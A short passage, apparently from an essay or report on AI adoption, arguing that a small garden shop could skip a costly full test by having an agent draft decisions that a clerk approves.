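For a small business, a full test often costs more than it could save. A single garden shop that pays a clerk €2,000 a year to settle 200 requests would have little reason to spend €14,000 on a test. The shop could instead let an agent collect the documents and draft each decision, and have the clerk approve every payment. It would then need only a small test of whether the drafts save the clerk time.
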